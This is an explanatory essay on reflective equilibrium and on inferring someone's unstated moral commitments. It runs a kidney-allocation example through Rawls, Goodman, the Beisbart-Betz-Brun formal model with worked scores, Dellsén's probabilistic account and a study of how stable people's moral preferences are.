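# Inferring unstated values by reflective equilibrium, and why stated judgements leave several value systems open

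## Reflective equilibrium and what a person has not said

Reflective equilibrium is a method for working out what to think about moral questions. A person starts from judgements they already hold, looks for general principles that would account for them, and revises judgements and principles in light of each other until the two agree. The name also refers to the resulting state of agreement. The method is the dominant one in moral and political philosophy, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*. Because the principles also apply to cases beyond those that prompted them, they give the person answers to questions they had never considered. An outsider can also use the method to infer, from what someone has said, what they are likely to think about other questions.

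Suppose Joan, a retired nurse, advises a hospital on who should get a donated kidney. She chose a patient of 30 who would gain twenty-five years of life over a patient of 70 who would gain six, and a patient of 45 who would gain fifteen years over one of 65 who would gain five. When a rich patient offered to pay for a new ward in return for the next kidney, she refused and said that nobody should move up the list by paying. The hospital now asks her to choose between a patient of 60 who would gain twelve years and a patient of 35 whose body would probably reject the organ after eight. Everything she has said so far is consistent with two views that conflict in this case. She may care about years gained, which favours the older patient, or she may think the young should come first because they have had less of life, which favours the younger one.

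### Goodman's rules and Rawls's judgements

Philosophers usually trace reflective equilibrium to Goodman's (1955) account of what justifies rules of inference in logic. *The New Riddle of Induction* argues that rules and particular inferences justify each other. We amend a rule if it yields an inference we are unwilling to accept, and we reject an inference if it breaks a rule we are unwilling to amend. Goodman granted that this looks circular but considered the circle virtuous, because rules and inferences need no justification beyond their agreement with each other.

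The chapter's comparison with defining a word is the part most relevant to Joan. To define "tree", we look for wording that covers what people call trees and excludes what they refuse to call trees. We can then use a definition that passes this test to decide cases that usage has left open. We can also use it to overrule usage, as we do when we define "fish" to exclude whales. Goodman remarked in passing that several sets of rules may be equally valid. The chapter is best known for "grue", an invented colour word that raises a related problem for predictions.

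Four years earlier, the political philosopher John Rawls had proposed something similar for ethics. *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (Rawls, 1951) begins by defining competent judges as people of at least normal intelligence who know the relevant facts, reason with an open mind and can imagine having other people's interests. Their judgements count only if they have nothing to fear or gain from the decision, have looked into the facts and heard all sides, and feel certain of the answer. The dispute must also be real, and other competent judges must decide similar cases the same way. Finally, the judge must not have reached the verdict by consciously applying an ethical principle, because a verdict derived from a principle cannot test that principle.

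Rawls then looked for principles that would lead a competent person who applied them to the same verdicts, case by case. He wanted as few principles as possible, and saw no gain in a separate one for each case. Inference to new cases depends on this requirement. Three separate principles, one for each of Joan's decisions, would match her record perfectly but imply nothing about the 60-year-old and the 35-year-old. Rawls also wanted principles to resolve new and difficult cases in a way that competent judges would find acceptable, much as a scientific theory should predict facts that nobody has yet observed.

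Rawls (1999) named the method in *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971, and simplified the conditions a judgement must meet to be included. A considered judgement is, in short, one that a person makes calmly, with adequate information and no personal stake. A principle is a general statement that yields verdicts on more than one case. Judgements can be general too, as Joan's remark about paying is, but a judgement expresses what she thinks, while a principle is a proposed description of what she thinks. For example, someone might propose the principle "Give the kidney to whoever gains the most years" on her behalf, and she may reject it.

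The book also replaced the panel of judges with a single person, which makes it possible to ask the question about Joan. Rawls observed that such a person is sure of some things, for instance that religious intolerance and racial discrimination are unjust, and unsure of others, such as the right distribution of wealth and authority. A good theory fits the firm convictions and gives "guidance where guidance is needed". Even the firm convictions are provisional, and a strong enough theory can lead the person to give them up.

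Rawls left out judgements that people make hesitantly. Joseph Raz objected that low confidence makes a judgement likely to be dropped during reflection but is no reason to exclude it beforehand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone with far-right convictions who feels a faint, unconfident pull towards equality. Excluding that pull at the start removes something that reflection might have strengthened. The loss is greater for anyone trying to infer unstated values, because a person's hesitant answers may be the only evidence about the questions on which they most need a theory.

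### The narrow and the wide form

The method has a narrow and a wide form. In narrow reflective equilibrium, the person considers only principles that already come close to their judgements, and smooths out the irregularities. Knight (2006), in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, describes the result as a set of considered judgements together with principles that systematise them economically. Joan might write down the principle "most years gained", check her past decisions against it and correct one that she got wrong because she had misread a chart. The result largely describes the outlook she already had.

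Wide reflective equilibrium also includes rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and theories about other subjects that bear on the choice. Joan would have to consider a lottery that gives every patient the same chance, or a rule that favours whoever has waited longest. She would test each rule on imaginary cases designed to show its weaknesses. She might need a view on whether a year of life matters as much to a person at 70 as at 30, and on how well doctors can predict survival. Rawls thought moral philosophy should aim at the wide form, and accepted that it might radically change a person's sense of justice. He doubted anyone could complete it, because nobody can examine every possible theory and every argument.

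Someone who wants to know what Joan values therefore faces a trade-off. The narrow form stays close to her current views but keeps many of her mistakes. The wide form can correct more of them, but it can also arrive at values she would have rejected when she answered the questions.

Norman Daniels, who did most to develop wide reflective equilibrium, added a condition: the background theories must draw on judgements other than the ones the principles are meant to explain. Otherwise the theories add no support for the principles. He worried that the principles might be accidental generalisations. For example, Joan picked the younger patient in both of her choices, which may reflect a conviction about age or may be an accident of the pairs the hospital showed her. Michael DePaul answered that enough cases would expose such accidents without help from background theory. He seems right about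 Joan's case, since the new pair of patients separates youth from years gained, but more cases would not be enough where two theories agree on every case.

### Three senses of an unstated commitment

A claim that Joan "is committed to" some view she has never expressed can mean three things, and they need different evidence.

A view that Joan has not stated may follow logically from what she has said. Suppose a patient offers the surgeon a holiday house for the next kidney. Joan has never considered houses, but she has said that nobody should move up the list by paying, and handing over a house is a way of paying. It follows that the patient should stay where he is. The inference needs the fact about the house as well as her judgement about money. According to *Reflective equilibrium* (Brun, Betz and Beisbart, 2025), the philosopher Manuel Cordes has argued that the match between a principle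 and a verdict on a case always depends on factual beliefs, so a change in those beliefs can overturn a principle. His example is double jeopardy, the principle in British law that barred the re-examination of decided cases, which came to clash with people's convictions once DNA testing existed. Joan need not accept the conclusion about the house. She may find it intolerable and take back her general statement, but she cannot consistently keep the statement, accept the fact and deny the conclusion.

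In a looser sense, Joan is committed to whatever the best theory of her judgements implies. If that theory is "most years gained", the new kidney should go to the patient of 60. She could deny this without contradicting anything she has said, so the commitment is only as certain as the claim that this theory is the best one. That claim depends on standards for comparing theories, which her answers about kidneys do not provide. Beisbart and Brun (2024), in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*, list accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness among the virtues of a good theory, and note that such virtues can conflict.

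The remaining sense concerns what Joan would accept if she thought the matter through, which can contradict what she has said. *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* gives an example. People often blame others for traits that those others could not have changed even if they had chosen to. When they hear the rule that nobody deserves blame for such traits, they frequently decide on reflection that the rule is right and their judgement was wrong. If Joan thinks badly of a patient for an inborn dullness, but would withdraw the blame on hearing the rule, then in this sense she is already committed to withdrawing it, despite her stated judgement.

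When a theory of someone's values covers a question on which they had no view, its answer is only a proposal to them. They may form a judgement that agrees with it or one that does not. If Joan looks at the two patients and cannot bring herself to pass over the 35-year-old, the theory was a poor guide to what she would accept, however well it fitted her earlier judgements. Beisbart, Betz and Brun have built a formal model of the method that makes the adjustments exact, but calculating exactly what a theory implies does not settle whether Joan would endorse it.

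### Three kinds of underdetermination

Underdetermination means that the available data fit two or more different value systems. Joan's case began with the simplest kind, too few judgements. "Most years gained" and "youngest first" give the same answer for every pair of patients she has seen, but different answers for the next pair. More judgements help. Brun and colleagues describe a proposal by Folke Tersman that a person should set aside any judgement that equally well-placed people dispute. Tersman accepts that this leaves fewer judgements and makes it more likely that reflection will not lead to a single result.

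Suppose Joan now chooses the 60-year-old, which eliminates "youngest first". She is then asked about two patients of the same age, one of whom would gain fewer years because of a disability, and she says that the hospital should toss a coin. That conflicts with "most years gained". She can give up the judgement, perhaps deciding that sympathy misled her, or amend the principle so that years lost to a disability no longer count against a patient. Either change brings her judgements and principles into agreement, but the two resulting systems give different answers about later cases like this one. Collecting more of her judgements may not remove the choice, because each new judgement is as open to revision as the old ones. Rawls asked whether a reflective equilibrium is unique and suggested that the starting judgements or the course of reflection might affect where a person ends up, but he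 set the question aside as out of reach.

Value systems can also agree on every verdict and differ in their reasons. One adviser gives the kidney to whoever gains the most years because that does the most good. Another does so because the rule is fair, in that a person with an equal chance of being either patient can expect more years of life under it than under any other rule. These advisers make the same choice between any two patients the hospital presents, so we could not tell from any list of Joan's choices which of them she resembles.

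Whether this last difference is a difference in the data depends on what counts as data. In the 1951 paper, a considered judgement states a preference without giving reasons, so any principles that reproduce the verdicts pass. In the later book, Rawls looks for principles that would lead us to our judgements "with their supporting reasons". By that standard, Joan's explanation of a choice is evidence as well as the choice itself, so the two advisers are no longer tied, provided she can explain her choice accurately. Rawls's late work describes a similar but milder case, in which utilitarians, Kantians and religious believers accept the same liberal political principles for different reasons and may well disagree about much else.

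### Whether agreement makes judgements credible

All of this concerns what Joan values. It doesn't show that she is right about kidneys, because people can value things they ought not to. Rawls at first presented the theory of justice as a description of a moral capacity, and compared it to describing a speaker's sense of grammar. In 1974 he called reflective equilibrium "a kind of psychology" that does not presuppose objective moral truths. But most of the debate about the method has concerned justification, including the best-known objection to it.

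Richard Brandt objected in 1979 that nobody had given a reason to think that a person's credence in a judgement (how strongly they believe it) corresponds to its credibility (how far it deserves belief). If the two do not correspond, making confident judgements consistent with each other may produce a set of beliefs that is consistently wrong. In 1985 he complained that reflective equilibrium seemed to amount to "no more than a re-shuffling of one's initial prejudices". The definition of a considered judgement does not rule out even extreme cases, such as Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath's later example of someone who judges, calmly and with full confidence, that morality requires killing at random.

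T. M. Scanlon replies to this objection that the justification comes from the process, in which people identify their considered judgements, learn more about them and perhaps change them as they examine principles that would account for them. That is a fair answer to the charge of re-shuffling, at least for wide reflective equilibrium, where arguments and outside theories can overturn a prejudice. But Scanlon allowed that a well-informed person might search conscientiously for equilibrium and still not be justified in accepting the resulting principles.

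Beisbart and Brun concede more to Brandt. They think coherence can raise credibility but cannot create it, so some of the judgements that survive reflection must have credibility of their own. They find it plausible that a normal person can tell with reasonable accuracy which judgements these are, and they admit that this assumes scepticism is false.

Brandt's gap between credence and credibility matters much less for the narrower question of what Joan values, since her firm beliefs are what we are investigating. But the judgements she states may not reflect what she believes. She may have repeated hospital policy, or given the answers she thought the committee wanted to hear. Her judgements would then be poor evidence of her own values, and a theory that fitted all of them would describe the hospital's values or the committee's.

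## How adjusting principles and judgements adds new commitments

Suppose Joan's answers do express what she believes. Neither Goodman nor Rawls specified how many of those judgements she should give up for a simpler principle. Without a rule for this trade-off, nobody can calculate which views she will end up with, including any she did not hold before. *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun, 2021) supplies such a rule, as part of a model of the method exact enough for a computer to run. The model's calculations show where new commitments come from.

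### Sentences and arguments

The model starts with a pool of sentences about one topic, including the negation of each sentence. A list of deductively valid arguments links the sentences. Neither the pool nor the list changes later.

A person's commitments are the sentences they accept. They cannot accept both a sentence and its negation, but their commitments can still conflict through an argument they have overlooked. They can also have no view on a sentence. A theory is also a set of sentences, called its principles, which must be consistent given all the arguments. Any sentence in the pool can be a principle, even a verdict on a single case. The content of a theory is everything that follows from its principles, including the principles themselves.

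The paper's worked examples use seven sentences, s1 to s7, with no meaning attached. They fit Joan's case if we read them like this:

- s1: The kidney goes to whoever would gain the most years.
- s2: The kidney goes to the youngest patient.
- s3: Of two patients aged 50, the one who would gain more years goes first.
- s4: A patient of 60 who would gain twelve years goes before one of 35 who would gain eight.
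- s5: A patient of 30 who would gain twenty-five years goes before one of 70 who would gain six.
- s6: A patient of 20 who would gain five years goes before one of 50 who would gain ten.
- s7: Of two patients who would each gain ten years, the younger goes first.

"Most years gained" implies s3, s4, s5 and not-s6 (the negation of s6). "Youngest first" implies s5, s6, s7 and not-s4. The two rules therefore agree on s5 and conflict over s4 and s6. "Most years gained" does not settle s7, where the gains are equal, and "youngest first" does not settle s3, where the ages are equal.

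### Three measures and a weighted sum

Beisbart and colleagues score each combination of commitments and theory on three measures. Each score is 1 − x², where x is a shortfall, so a perfect score is 1. Squaring x penalises large shortfalls disproportionately more than small ones.

Account measures how closely the commitments match the theory's content. We go through the pool, treating each sentence and its negation as one item, and add up penalties:

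- 0 if the person and the theory agree, or if both are silent
- 0.3 if the theory implies something on which the person has no view
- 1 if the person has a view and the theory is silent
- 1 if the person and the theory contradict each other

If D is the total and N the number of items (seven here), then for commitments C and theory T:

A(C, T) = 1 − (D/N)²

Faithfulness compares the current commitments with the initial ones, C₀. There is a penalty of 1 for each initial commitment that the person has dropped or reversed, and no penalty for a new view where they had none before. If D₀ is this total:

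F(C | C₀) = 1 − (D₀/N)²

Systematicity depends on the theory alone, and rewards theories that derive much from few principles:

S(T) = 1 − ((number of principles − 1) / (number of sentences in the content))²

A theory with no principles scores 0. The overall score, Z, is a weighted sum in which the three weights add up to 1:

Z = αA·A + αS·S + αF·F

In the paper's examples the weights are 0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness.

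New commitments arise because account and faithfulness have different penalties. A theory usually implies things that the person has not said. Each of these lowers account until the person accepts it, and accepting it does not lower faithfulness. So once a theory is in place, accepting its implications where the person had no view can only raise Z. Beisbart and colleagues designed it this way deliberately. They wanted people to have an incentive to accept what follows from their own commitments, and they think this fits Goodman's idea of agreement between rules and inferences.

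### The steps, and why they come to an end

The person begins with their initial commitments and an arbitrary theory. They hold the commitments fixed, compare every consistent theory and adopt the one with the highest Z. Faithfulness is the same for all of these theories, so only account and systematicity affect the choice. Then they hold the new theory fixed, compare every possible set of commitments and adopt the set with the highest Z. Systematicity is now constant, so the choice balances account against faithfulness. They repeat the two steps until neither changes anything. In a tie, they keep what they have if it is among the best options, and otherwise choose at random.

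Adjusting the theory and commitments in this way always ends, because there are finitely many states and the person can never return to one they have left. A person can accept, reject or have no view on each of seven sentences, so there are 3⁷ = 2,187 possible sets of commitments, and the number of theories is also finite. Ties favour the existing theory or commitments, so every step that changes something raises the score Z, and any earlier state would have a lower score than the present one.

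The adjustments stop at a state called a fixed point, which need not have the highest possible Z. The strictest standard, full equilibrium, requires both the highest possible Z and commitments that exactly match the theory's content.

### Three judgements become six commitments

In the paper's case A, the person starts with s3, s4 and s5. On our reading, Joan has judged that of two 50-year-olds, the one with more years should go first, that the 60-year-old should go before the 35-year-old, and that the 30-year-old should go before the 70-year-old. The paper gives her final state, and we can calculate the intermediate scores from its formulas.

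| Theory | Commitments | Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | s3, s4, s5 | 0.816 | 0 | 1 | 0.386 |
| s3, s4, s5 | s3, s4, s5 | 0.998 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.862 |
| s1 | s3, s4, s5 | 0.983 | 1 | 1 | 0.994 |
| s1 | s1, not-s2, s3, s4, s5, not-s6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The theory in the second row merely repeats her judgements. It fits them almost perfectly but needs three principles to produce a content of four sentences (the fourth is not-s2, because s4 rules out "youngest first"). Its systematicity is therefore 1 − (2/4)² = 0.75.

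"Most years gained" scores higher. It is a single principle, so it has perfect systematicity, and it implies all three judgements. It also implies s1 itself, not-s2 and not-s6, on which Joan has no view. Each of these adds 0.3 to D, so D is 0.9 and account is 1 − (0.9/7)² = 0.983. The total is 0.35 × 0.983 + 0.55 × 1 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.994, which is higher than for any other theory.

Joan then revises her commitments. If she accepts the three missing sentences, account rises to 1 and faithfulness stays at 1, because she has given nothing up. Z reaches its maximum, and a further round changes nothing.

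Only one of the three additions follows logically from what she said. Since s2 implies not-s4, and she accepts s4, she cannot consistently accept s2. She could have accepted s6 or rejected s1 without contradicting her three judgements. She is committed to not-s6 and s1 only in the looser sense that they follow from the best theory of her judgements. Not-s6 concerns a pair of patients nobody has asked her about, and it means that the 20-year-old who would gain five years does not go first. She still has no view on s7, since the theory implies neither s7 nor its negation, and adopting a view would add a full point to the account penalties.

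The three additions together raise Z by only 0.006. Joan makes them because faithfulness does not penalise new commitments. If it penalised each one by 0.3, the best response to s1 would be to accept two of the three and leave the third open. How far the model extends a person's views therefore depends on a penalty that its designers chose.

The result also depends on which sentences are in the pool. Suppose we added an eighth sentence, the conjunction of s3, s4 and s5. As a theory, it would count as one principle and score 1 for systematicity. It would leave Joan with two implications she had not accepted, itself and not-s2, whereas s1 would now leave her with four. The new sentence would beat s1 by 0.998 to 0.992, and Joan would end with no view on the 20-year-old. Beisbart and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest leaving out complicated principles, noting that a pool need not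 contain every conjunction of its sentences. That seems reasonable, but someone then has to decide what counts as a single principle before the model can count principles.

### When the method takes a judgement back

In case B, Joan also accepts s2, that the youngest patient goes first. Her commitments are now inconsistent, because s2 implies not-s4. When she looks for a theory, "most years gained" scores 0.982 and accounts for three of her four judgements. "Youngest first" scores 0.940. It accounts for s2 and s5, but it contradicts s4 and implies nothing about s3.

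With s1 as her theory, keeping s2 would lower Z by 0.35 × (1/7)² = 0.007 through account, while giving it up lowers Z by only 0.10 × (1/7)² = 0.002 through faithfulness. So she gives it up and ends in the same state as in case A, with a Z of 0.998. She also becomes committed to the negation of s2, that the youngest should not go first. Dropping the judgement and reversing it reduce faithfulness by the same amount, but reversing it fits her theory better.

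We hope the method will resolve contradictions, but case D is less comfortable because the person gives up a judgement that contradicts none of her others. She starts with s3, s4, s5, not-s6 and s7. In Joan's terms, she prefers more years throughout, but thinks the younger patient should go first when the gains are equal. Many people would regard that last judgement as a sensible tie-breaker. In the best state, however, she has dropped it, because keeping it as a second principle would lower systematicity by 0.011, while dropping it lowers faithfulness by 0.002.

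A judgement can even be reversed for the sake of simplicity. Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, applied the model to four sentences about killing one person to save several:

1. A judge must not frame and execute an innocent person to save five hostages from rioters.
2. A bystander at a switch may divert a runaway trolley so that one workman dies instead of five.
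3. A bystander on a bridge must not push a fat man in front of the trolley to save the five.
4. A person must let five die if saving them requires killing someone.

The person starts by accepting the first three sentences, which are consistent with each other. The fourth sentence implies the first and the third but contradicts the second. With Freivogel's weights of 0.55 for account, 0.35 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness, the process ends with the fourth sentence as the only principle, and with the person committed to the view that the bystander at the switch may not divert the trolley.

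Reversing the judgement about the switch gives a higher Z than keeping all three judgements as principles and rejecting the fourth sentence. If the person had kept them, account and faithfulness would both be 1, but systematicity would be 0.75 and Z would be 0.913. Reversing the judgement lowers faithfulness to 1 − (1/4)² = 0.938 but leaves account and systematicity at 1, so Z is 0.994. The best state would keep the judgement if faithfulness had more weight than account, or more than four times the weight of systematicity.

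Many people are surer of their judgement about the bystander at the switch than of any general rule against killing, and would treat the case as a counterexample to the rule. The model cannot represent this difference in confidence because it gives every commitment equal weight. Beisbart and colleagues say that weights for individual commitments would be easy to add, and that they omitted them to keep the number of adjustable quantities low. This omission is serious when the model is used to infer a person's values, because the inferred values can include the opposite of a conviction the person holds firmly.

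### How often the process finds the best state

Because the person revises either their theory or their commitments at each step, but never both, they can stop too early. Freivogel and Cacean (2024), in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, compare the possible states to the squares of a chessboard, with a row for each set of commitments and a column for each theory. At each step the person compares only the squares in their current row or column. Their square may be the best in both even though there is a better one elsewhere on the board, which they could reach only by changing their theory and commitments together.

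Beisbart and colleagues tested how often this happens. In 500 runs, they kept the seven-sentence example and its weights but drew the initial commitments at random, and 95% of runs ended in a state with the highest possible Z. In another 500, they kept the initial commitments of their four cases and varied the weights at random, and 88% did. Fewer runs met the stricter standard of a full equilibrium. In the first sample, 75% of the runs that reached the highest Z met it, or about 71% of all runs. In the second, 65% did, or about 57% of all runs.

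All of these runs used one small network of arguments. Freivogel and Cacean tried 200 randomly generated networks, each with six to nine sentences plus their negations, and 36 combinations of weights. They also compared four versions of the model. Two used the formula 1 − x instead of 1 − x², since the original paper gives no reason for the square. One version with each formula let the person change their view of only one sentence per step, which is closer to how people revise their opinions.

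Across 576,000 set-ups, they found that the results depended crucially on the network, the number of sentences, the weights and the initial commitments. No version was best at everything, and they declined to draw a general conclusion about how well the model performs. The versions that compare all options at each step still usually ended in a state with the highest Z, but full equilibria were fairly rare. There were often several best states, a problem discussed in a later section.

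They found that, in the versions without the square, the result depends on whether account or faithfulness has more weight. If account has more, the commitments in the best state always coincide with the theory's content, so the person accepts every implication and gives up whatever does not fit. The person keeps every initial commitment if faithfulness has more weight, whether or not the theory fits it. If faithfulness has no weight at all, any single principle with its implications is a best state, whatever the person said at the start. "Youngest first" would then be as good a result for Joan as "most years gained", even though she has rejected one of the verdicts that "youngest first" implies. Freivogel and Cacean left such extreme weights out of their simulations because they break the model.

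They also identify a flaw in the measure of systematicity. Any theory with one principle scores 1, regardless of how much follows from it, so a rule that covers only pairs of 50-year-olds scores the same as one that covers every patient. The reach that Rawls wanted therefore does not raise a one-principle theory's score. In case A, the broad rule wins because it accounts for more of Joan's judgements. Freivogel and Cacean considered several replacements, but none met all six of their criteria for a good measure.

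The number of sentences is another obstacle. A published reconstruction of one philosophical article on the trolley problem needs 25, not counting negations. Comparing every set of commitments would mean checking about 850 billion sets at each step. Versions that change one sentence at a time avoid this, but they miss the best state more often as the number of sentences grows. Freivogel and Cacean tested pools of at most nine sentences, far fewer than a realistic moral outlook would need, and they say their results give no solid basis for extrapolating.

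The model also omits some things that more computing power would not supply. The pool of sentences is fixed, so Joan can never think of a principle outside it. None of the seven sentences mentions a lottery, for instance, so the model could not reveal that she favours one. A principle accounts for a judgement only by implying it, which excludes principles that only make a judgement likely. The model does not represent background theories separately, although its list of arguments can include ones that hold only given some theory or fact. Freivogel adds that people in the model never talk to each other, so they never reconsider because someone they respect has reached a different equilibrium.

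### Probabilities instead of penalties

The philosopher Finnur Dellsén has proposed a model that represents how strongly a person holds each judgement as a credence from 0 to 1. Accepting a theory, in contrast, means being prepared to use it as a premise, which is a yes-or-no matter.

Dellsén's model links credence to acceptance by comparing comprehensive theories, which answer every question the person has about the topic. Joan is in reflective equilibrium if her credences obey the laws of probability and everything she accepts follows from the comprehensive theory she considers more probable than any other. Whatever she accepts is then consistent, and she is prepared to accept whatever follows from it. Dellsén rejects the simpler rule of accepting any claim with a credence of at least, say, 0.75. If Joan gave two independent claims a credence of 0.8 each, under that rule she would accept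 both but not their conjunction, which has a probability of only 0.64.

Suppose Joan gives 0.40 to a complete version of "most years gained", 0.35 to "youngest first" and 0.25 to "longest wait first". The 35-year-old has waited longer than the 60-year-old, so the second and third theories both favour the 35-year-old, and Joan's credence that this patient should get the kidney is 0.60. But in Dellsén's model she accepts that the 60-year-old should get it, because that follows from "most years gained", the most probable single theory. Dellsén defends such results as a fair picture of how philosophers reason when they accept an implausible consequence for the sake of a theory that is plausible as a whole. The model is less suited to predicting what Joan would say about the two patients, since she thinks the conclusion it has her accept is probably wrong.

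In the earlier model, Beisbart and colleagues add a theory's implications because leaving them out lowers the score, and the person's view stays open on questions the theory doesn't cover. In this model, a comprehensive theory implies an answer to every question the person has, so if Joan wonders who should go first when the gains are equal, she can get an answer from the theory she accepts. Accepting a verdict also doesn't change her credences. She can accept that the bystander may not divert the trolley and still doubt it, whereas in Freivogel's example the new view replaces the old one.

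Firm convictions have more influence in this model. If Joan is 95% sure that the bystander may divert the trolley, all the theories that forbid it share the remaining 5%. One of them could still be the most probable theory, but only if the other 95% were divided among so many theories that none had a larger share.

Dellsén describes the end state but leaves open how a person should reach it, including how they should repair credences that break the laws of probability. The model also has no separate measure of simplicity. Instead, Dellsén relies on other philosophers' arguments that, given plausible assumptions about people's credences, simpler and more unified theories tend to receive higher probabilities.

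The main difficulty for an outsider trying to work out Joan's values is obtaining her credences. The model requires her degree of belief in complete theories of who should get a kidney, including theories that no one has formulated, and a handful of verdicts about patients does not provide these. Beisbart and colleagues can start from three verdicts only because someone else has already chosen the sentences, arguments, penalties and weights.

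## When an inferred commitment can be ascribed to the person

In the formal model, Joan became committed to the view that a 20-year-old who would gain five years does not take priority over a 50-year-old who would gain ten, though nobody had mentioned these two patients to her. Whether this is also her own view depends partly on whether her principles describe something that was in her mind before anyone asked, or whether she settles on them only as she thinks the matter through.

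### Principles as a grammar

Rawls proposed the descriptive reading in section 9 of *A Theory of Justice*, where he compared moral theory to the study of grammar. *Reviving Rawls' Linguistic Analogy* explains that linguists use "grammar" to mean the rules that let a speaker unconsciously produce and understand a limitless range of sentences. English speakers say "a big red house" and not "a red big house", although few could state the rule for adjective order. A linguist infers the rule from the phrases that speakers accept and reject, and the rule also applies to phrases nobody has yet uttered. Rawls thought a sense of justice might be similar, and that the principles behind it might go well beyond the familiar precepts.

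If that is right, anyone who infers Joan's unstated commitments is discovering something about her. She already had a view about the 20-year-old, just as a speaker already has a view about a phrase they have never heard.

John Mikhail, a legal scholar, has developed the comparison in detail. Mikhail (2007), in *Universal moral grammar*, starts from people's intuitions about carefully selected cases, many of them drawn from law, and looks for rules that would yield those intuitions. For the trolley cases he proposes two rules that people know without being able to state them. One prohibits intentional battery, which is roughly deliberate harmful contact with someone who has not consented to it. The other is the principle of double effect, which permits an otherwise prohibited act under four conditions:

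- The agent does not intend the harm, either as a goal or as a means.
- The agent does intend the good result.
- The good result outweighs the harm.
- No morally better option is available.

The bystander at the switch diverts the trolley to get it away from the five workmen. The death of the man on the side track is a side effect, because the plan would still work if that track were empty. The act meets all four conditions. On the bridge, the plan fails unless the trolley hits the fat man, so the bystander intends the harm as a means and the exception does not apply. The two rules therefore reproduce the common judgement that diverting the trolley is permissible and pushing the man is not. Keeping the simpler rule against killing in Freivogel's example would require reversing the judgement about the switch.

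Mikhail says that the evidence for an innate moral faculty is inconclusive but gives the idea at least modest support. The two rules also seem incomplete. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, asked academics to rate acts from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). Some read about a person who pushes a hiker in front of a runaway boxcar to save five people, and others about a person who pulls a lever to drop someone into its path. Both acts use a death as a means, so Mikhail's rules treat them alike, but the average rating was 5.3 for pushing and 4.5 for dropping. The rules might still be right about which acts people consider permissible, since they don't cover degrees of badness, but a full description of the capacity would also need to account for physical contact.

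Rawls noticed a limit to the comparison with grammar. A linguist's theory seldom changes what speakers find grammatical, but people who see the principles behind their moral judgements may want to change them. If Joan learns that she has been favouring patients who resemble her own children, she will probably stop.

### Commitments that reflection makes

On the opposing reading, reflection partly creates the commitments it reaches. Norman Daniels points out in his earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that people can add new beliefs during the process as well as modify old ones, and can reach a conclusion about what to do when they had not been at all sure before. They may revise that conclusion when something new occurs to them.

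Suppose Joan says that everyone on the waiting list for a kidney deserves "a fair go", but has never asked herself what that means. It could mean an equal chance of getting the kidney, which supports a lottery, or a chance at a life of normal length, which favours the young. Her notion rules out selling the kidney but is compatible with both of these readings. If she thinks about it and decides she means a chance at a life of normal length, she has made her notion more precise, not discovered an answer she already held.

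According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, François Schroeter's *Reflective equilibrium and antitheory* (2004) treats half-formed starting points like this one as "a central constraint" on reflection. Such a constraint may explain how reflection could add something without being arbitrary. Joan can spell out "a fair go" in more than one way, but if she ended up giving kidneys to the highest bidder, we would say she had abandoned the notion rather than clarified it.

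Elijah Millgram's *Some Uses of Reflective Equilibrium* quotes an author who dismisses checks for coherence and clarity as trivial, because they only "make explicit and render consistent what is essentially already there". That may be true when Joan corrects a verdict she based on a misread chart. It seems wrong about "a fair go", because nothing already there favoured one meaning over the other.

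The two readings differ on whether Joan has a commitment before she reflects. If her principles work like a grammar, she is already committed to a verdict on the lottery, and a good enough investigator could find it. If reflection creates the commitment, she has none until she settles on a meaning, and before then we can only estimate which meaning she is likely to choose. Each reading may be right about some questions. Quick, widely shared reactions to the trolley cases look more like the product of a grammar, while a policy for a waiting list looks more like something a person has to work out.

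### From "implied" to "committed"

On both readings, what Joan's principles imply can differ from what she is committed to. A sentence can be both part of a systematic account of a subject and something a person accepts, but it need not be both, as Baumberger and Brun point out in *Reflective Equilibrium and Understanding*.

If we tell Joan that "most years gained" implies that the 20-year-old should wait, she may find this so unwelcome that she drops the principle, just as she could take back her statement about paying. Rechnitzer and Schmidt (2022), in *Reflective Equilibrium Is Enough*, describe people as exploring the consequences of both accepting the verdict and changing the theory before they settle on either. So showing Joan an implication of her principles shows that she has a choice to make. To say that she is committed to the verdict, we also need evidence that she would rather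 accept it than give up the principle.

Even if Joan would keep the principle, she does not already hold everything that follows from it. A waiting list of 100 patients contains 4,950 pairs, and "most years gained" ranks the patients in every pair where the gains differ. Joan has never thought about most of these pairs, and many of the verdicts depend on medical facts she does not know. If people held every consequence of their beliefs, anyone who accepted the axioms of arithmetic would believe all of its theorems. Joan's principle instead obliges her to accept a consequence or revise something else once someone points the consequence out. That obligation may be all a philosopher means by "commitment". A hospital that wants to know what Joan would decide needs to make and test a stronger claim.

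### Predicting judgements held back from the fitting

One test is prediction. An investigator collects forty of Joan's judgements, fits a theory to thirty and checks whether it predicts the other ten. If it does, the theory captures more than the cases used to build it. The test suits the grammar reading particularly well, because it does not require Joan to be able to recognise or state the theory.

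A theory can pass the test because the ten cases are too much like the thirty. If the younger patient would gain more years in all forty pairs, as in Joan's first two choices, "youngest first" and "most years gained" predict the same choices, and the test cannot distinguish them. A theory can also fail because Joan's answers vary. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people the same questions about kidneys repeatedly over two weeks to measure how much such answers vary.

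Participants chose between two patients in 60 scenarios per session, for up to ten sessions. Six scenarios came up in every session, with the layout rearranged to make them harder to recognise. Three had an obvious answer and three were meant to divide opinion. One of the difficult scenarios paired a patient who would gain 25 years and had waited five with a patient who would gain 20 and had waited seven. The patients also differed in weight, the number of elderly people who depended on them and the number of hours they would be able to work.

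The researchers recruited 30 people for the first study and 82 for the second. They analysed only those who gave at least 300 answers, 19 in the first study and 52 in the second. For each pair of patients, they measured stability as the percentage of times a participant chose the patient they favoured more often, so the minimum was 50%. In the second study, average stability was at least 99% for the obvious pairs and between 86% and 88% for the difficult ones. Only five of the 52 people answered consistently on all six pairs. These were small American samples with nothing at stake, and doctors or patients might have answered differently.

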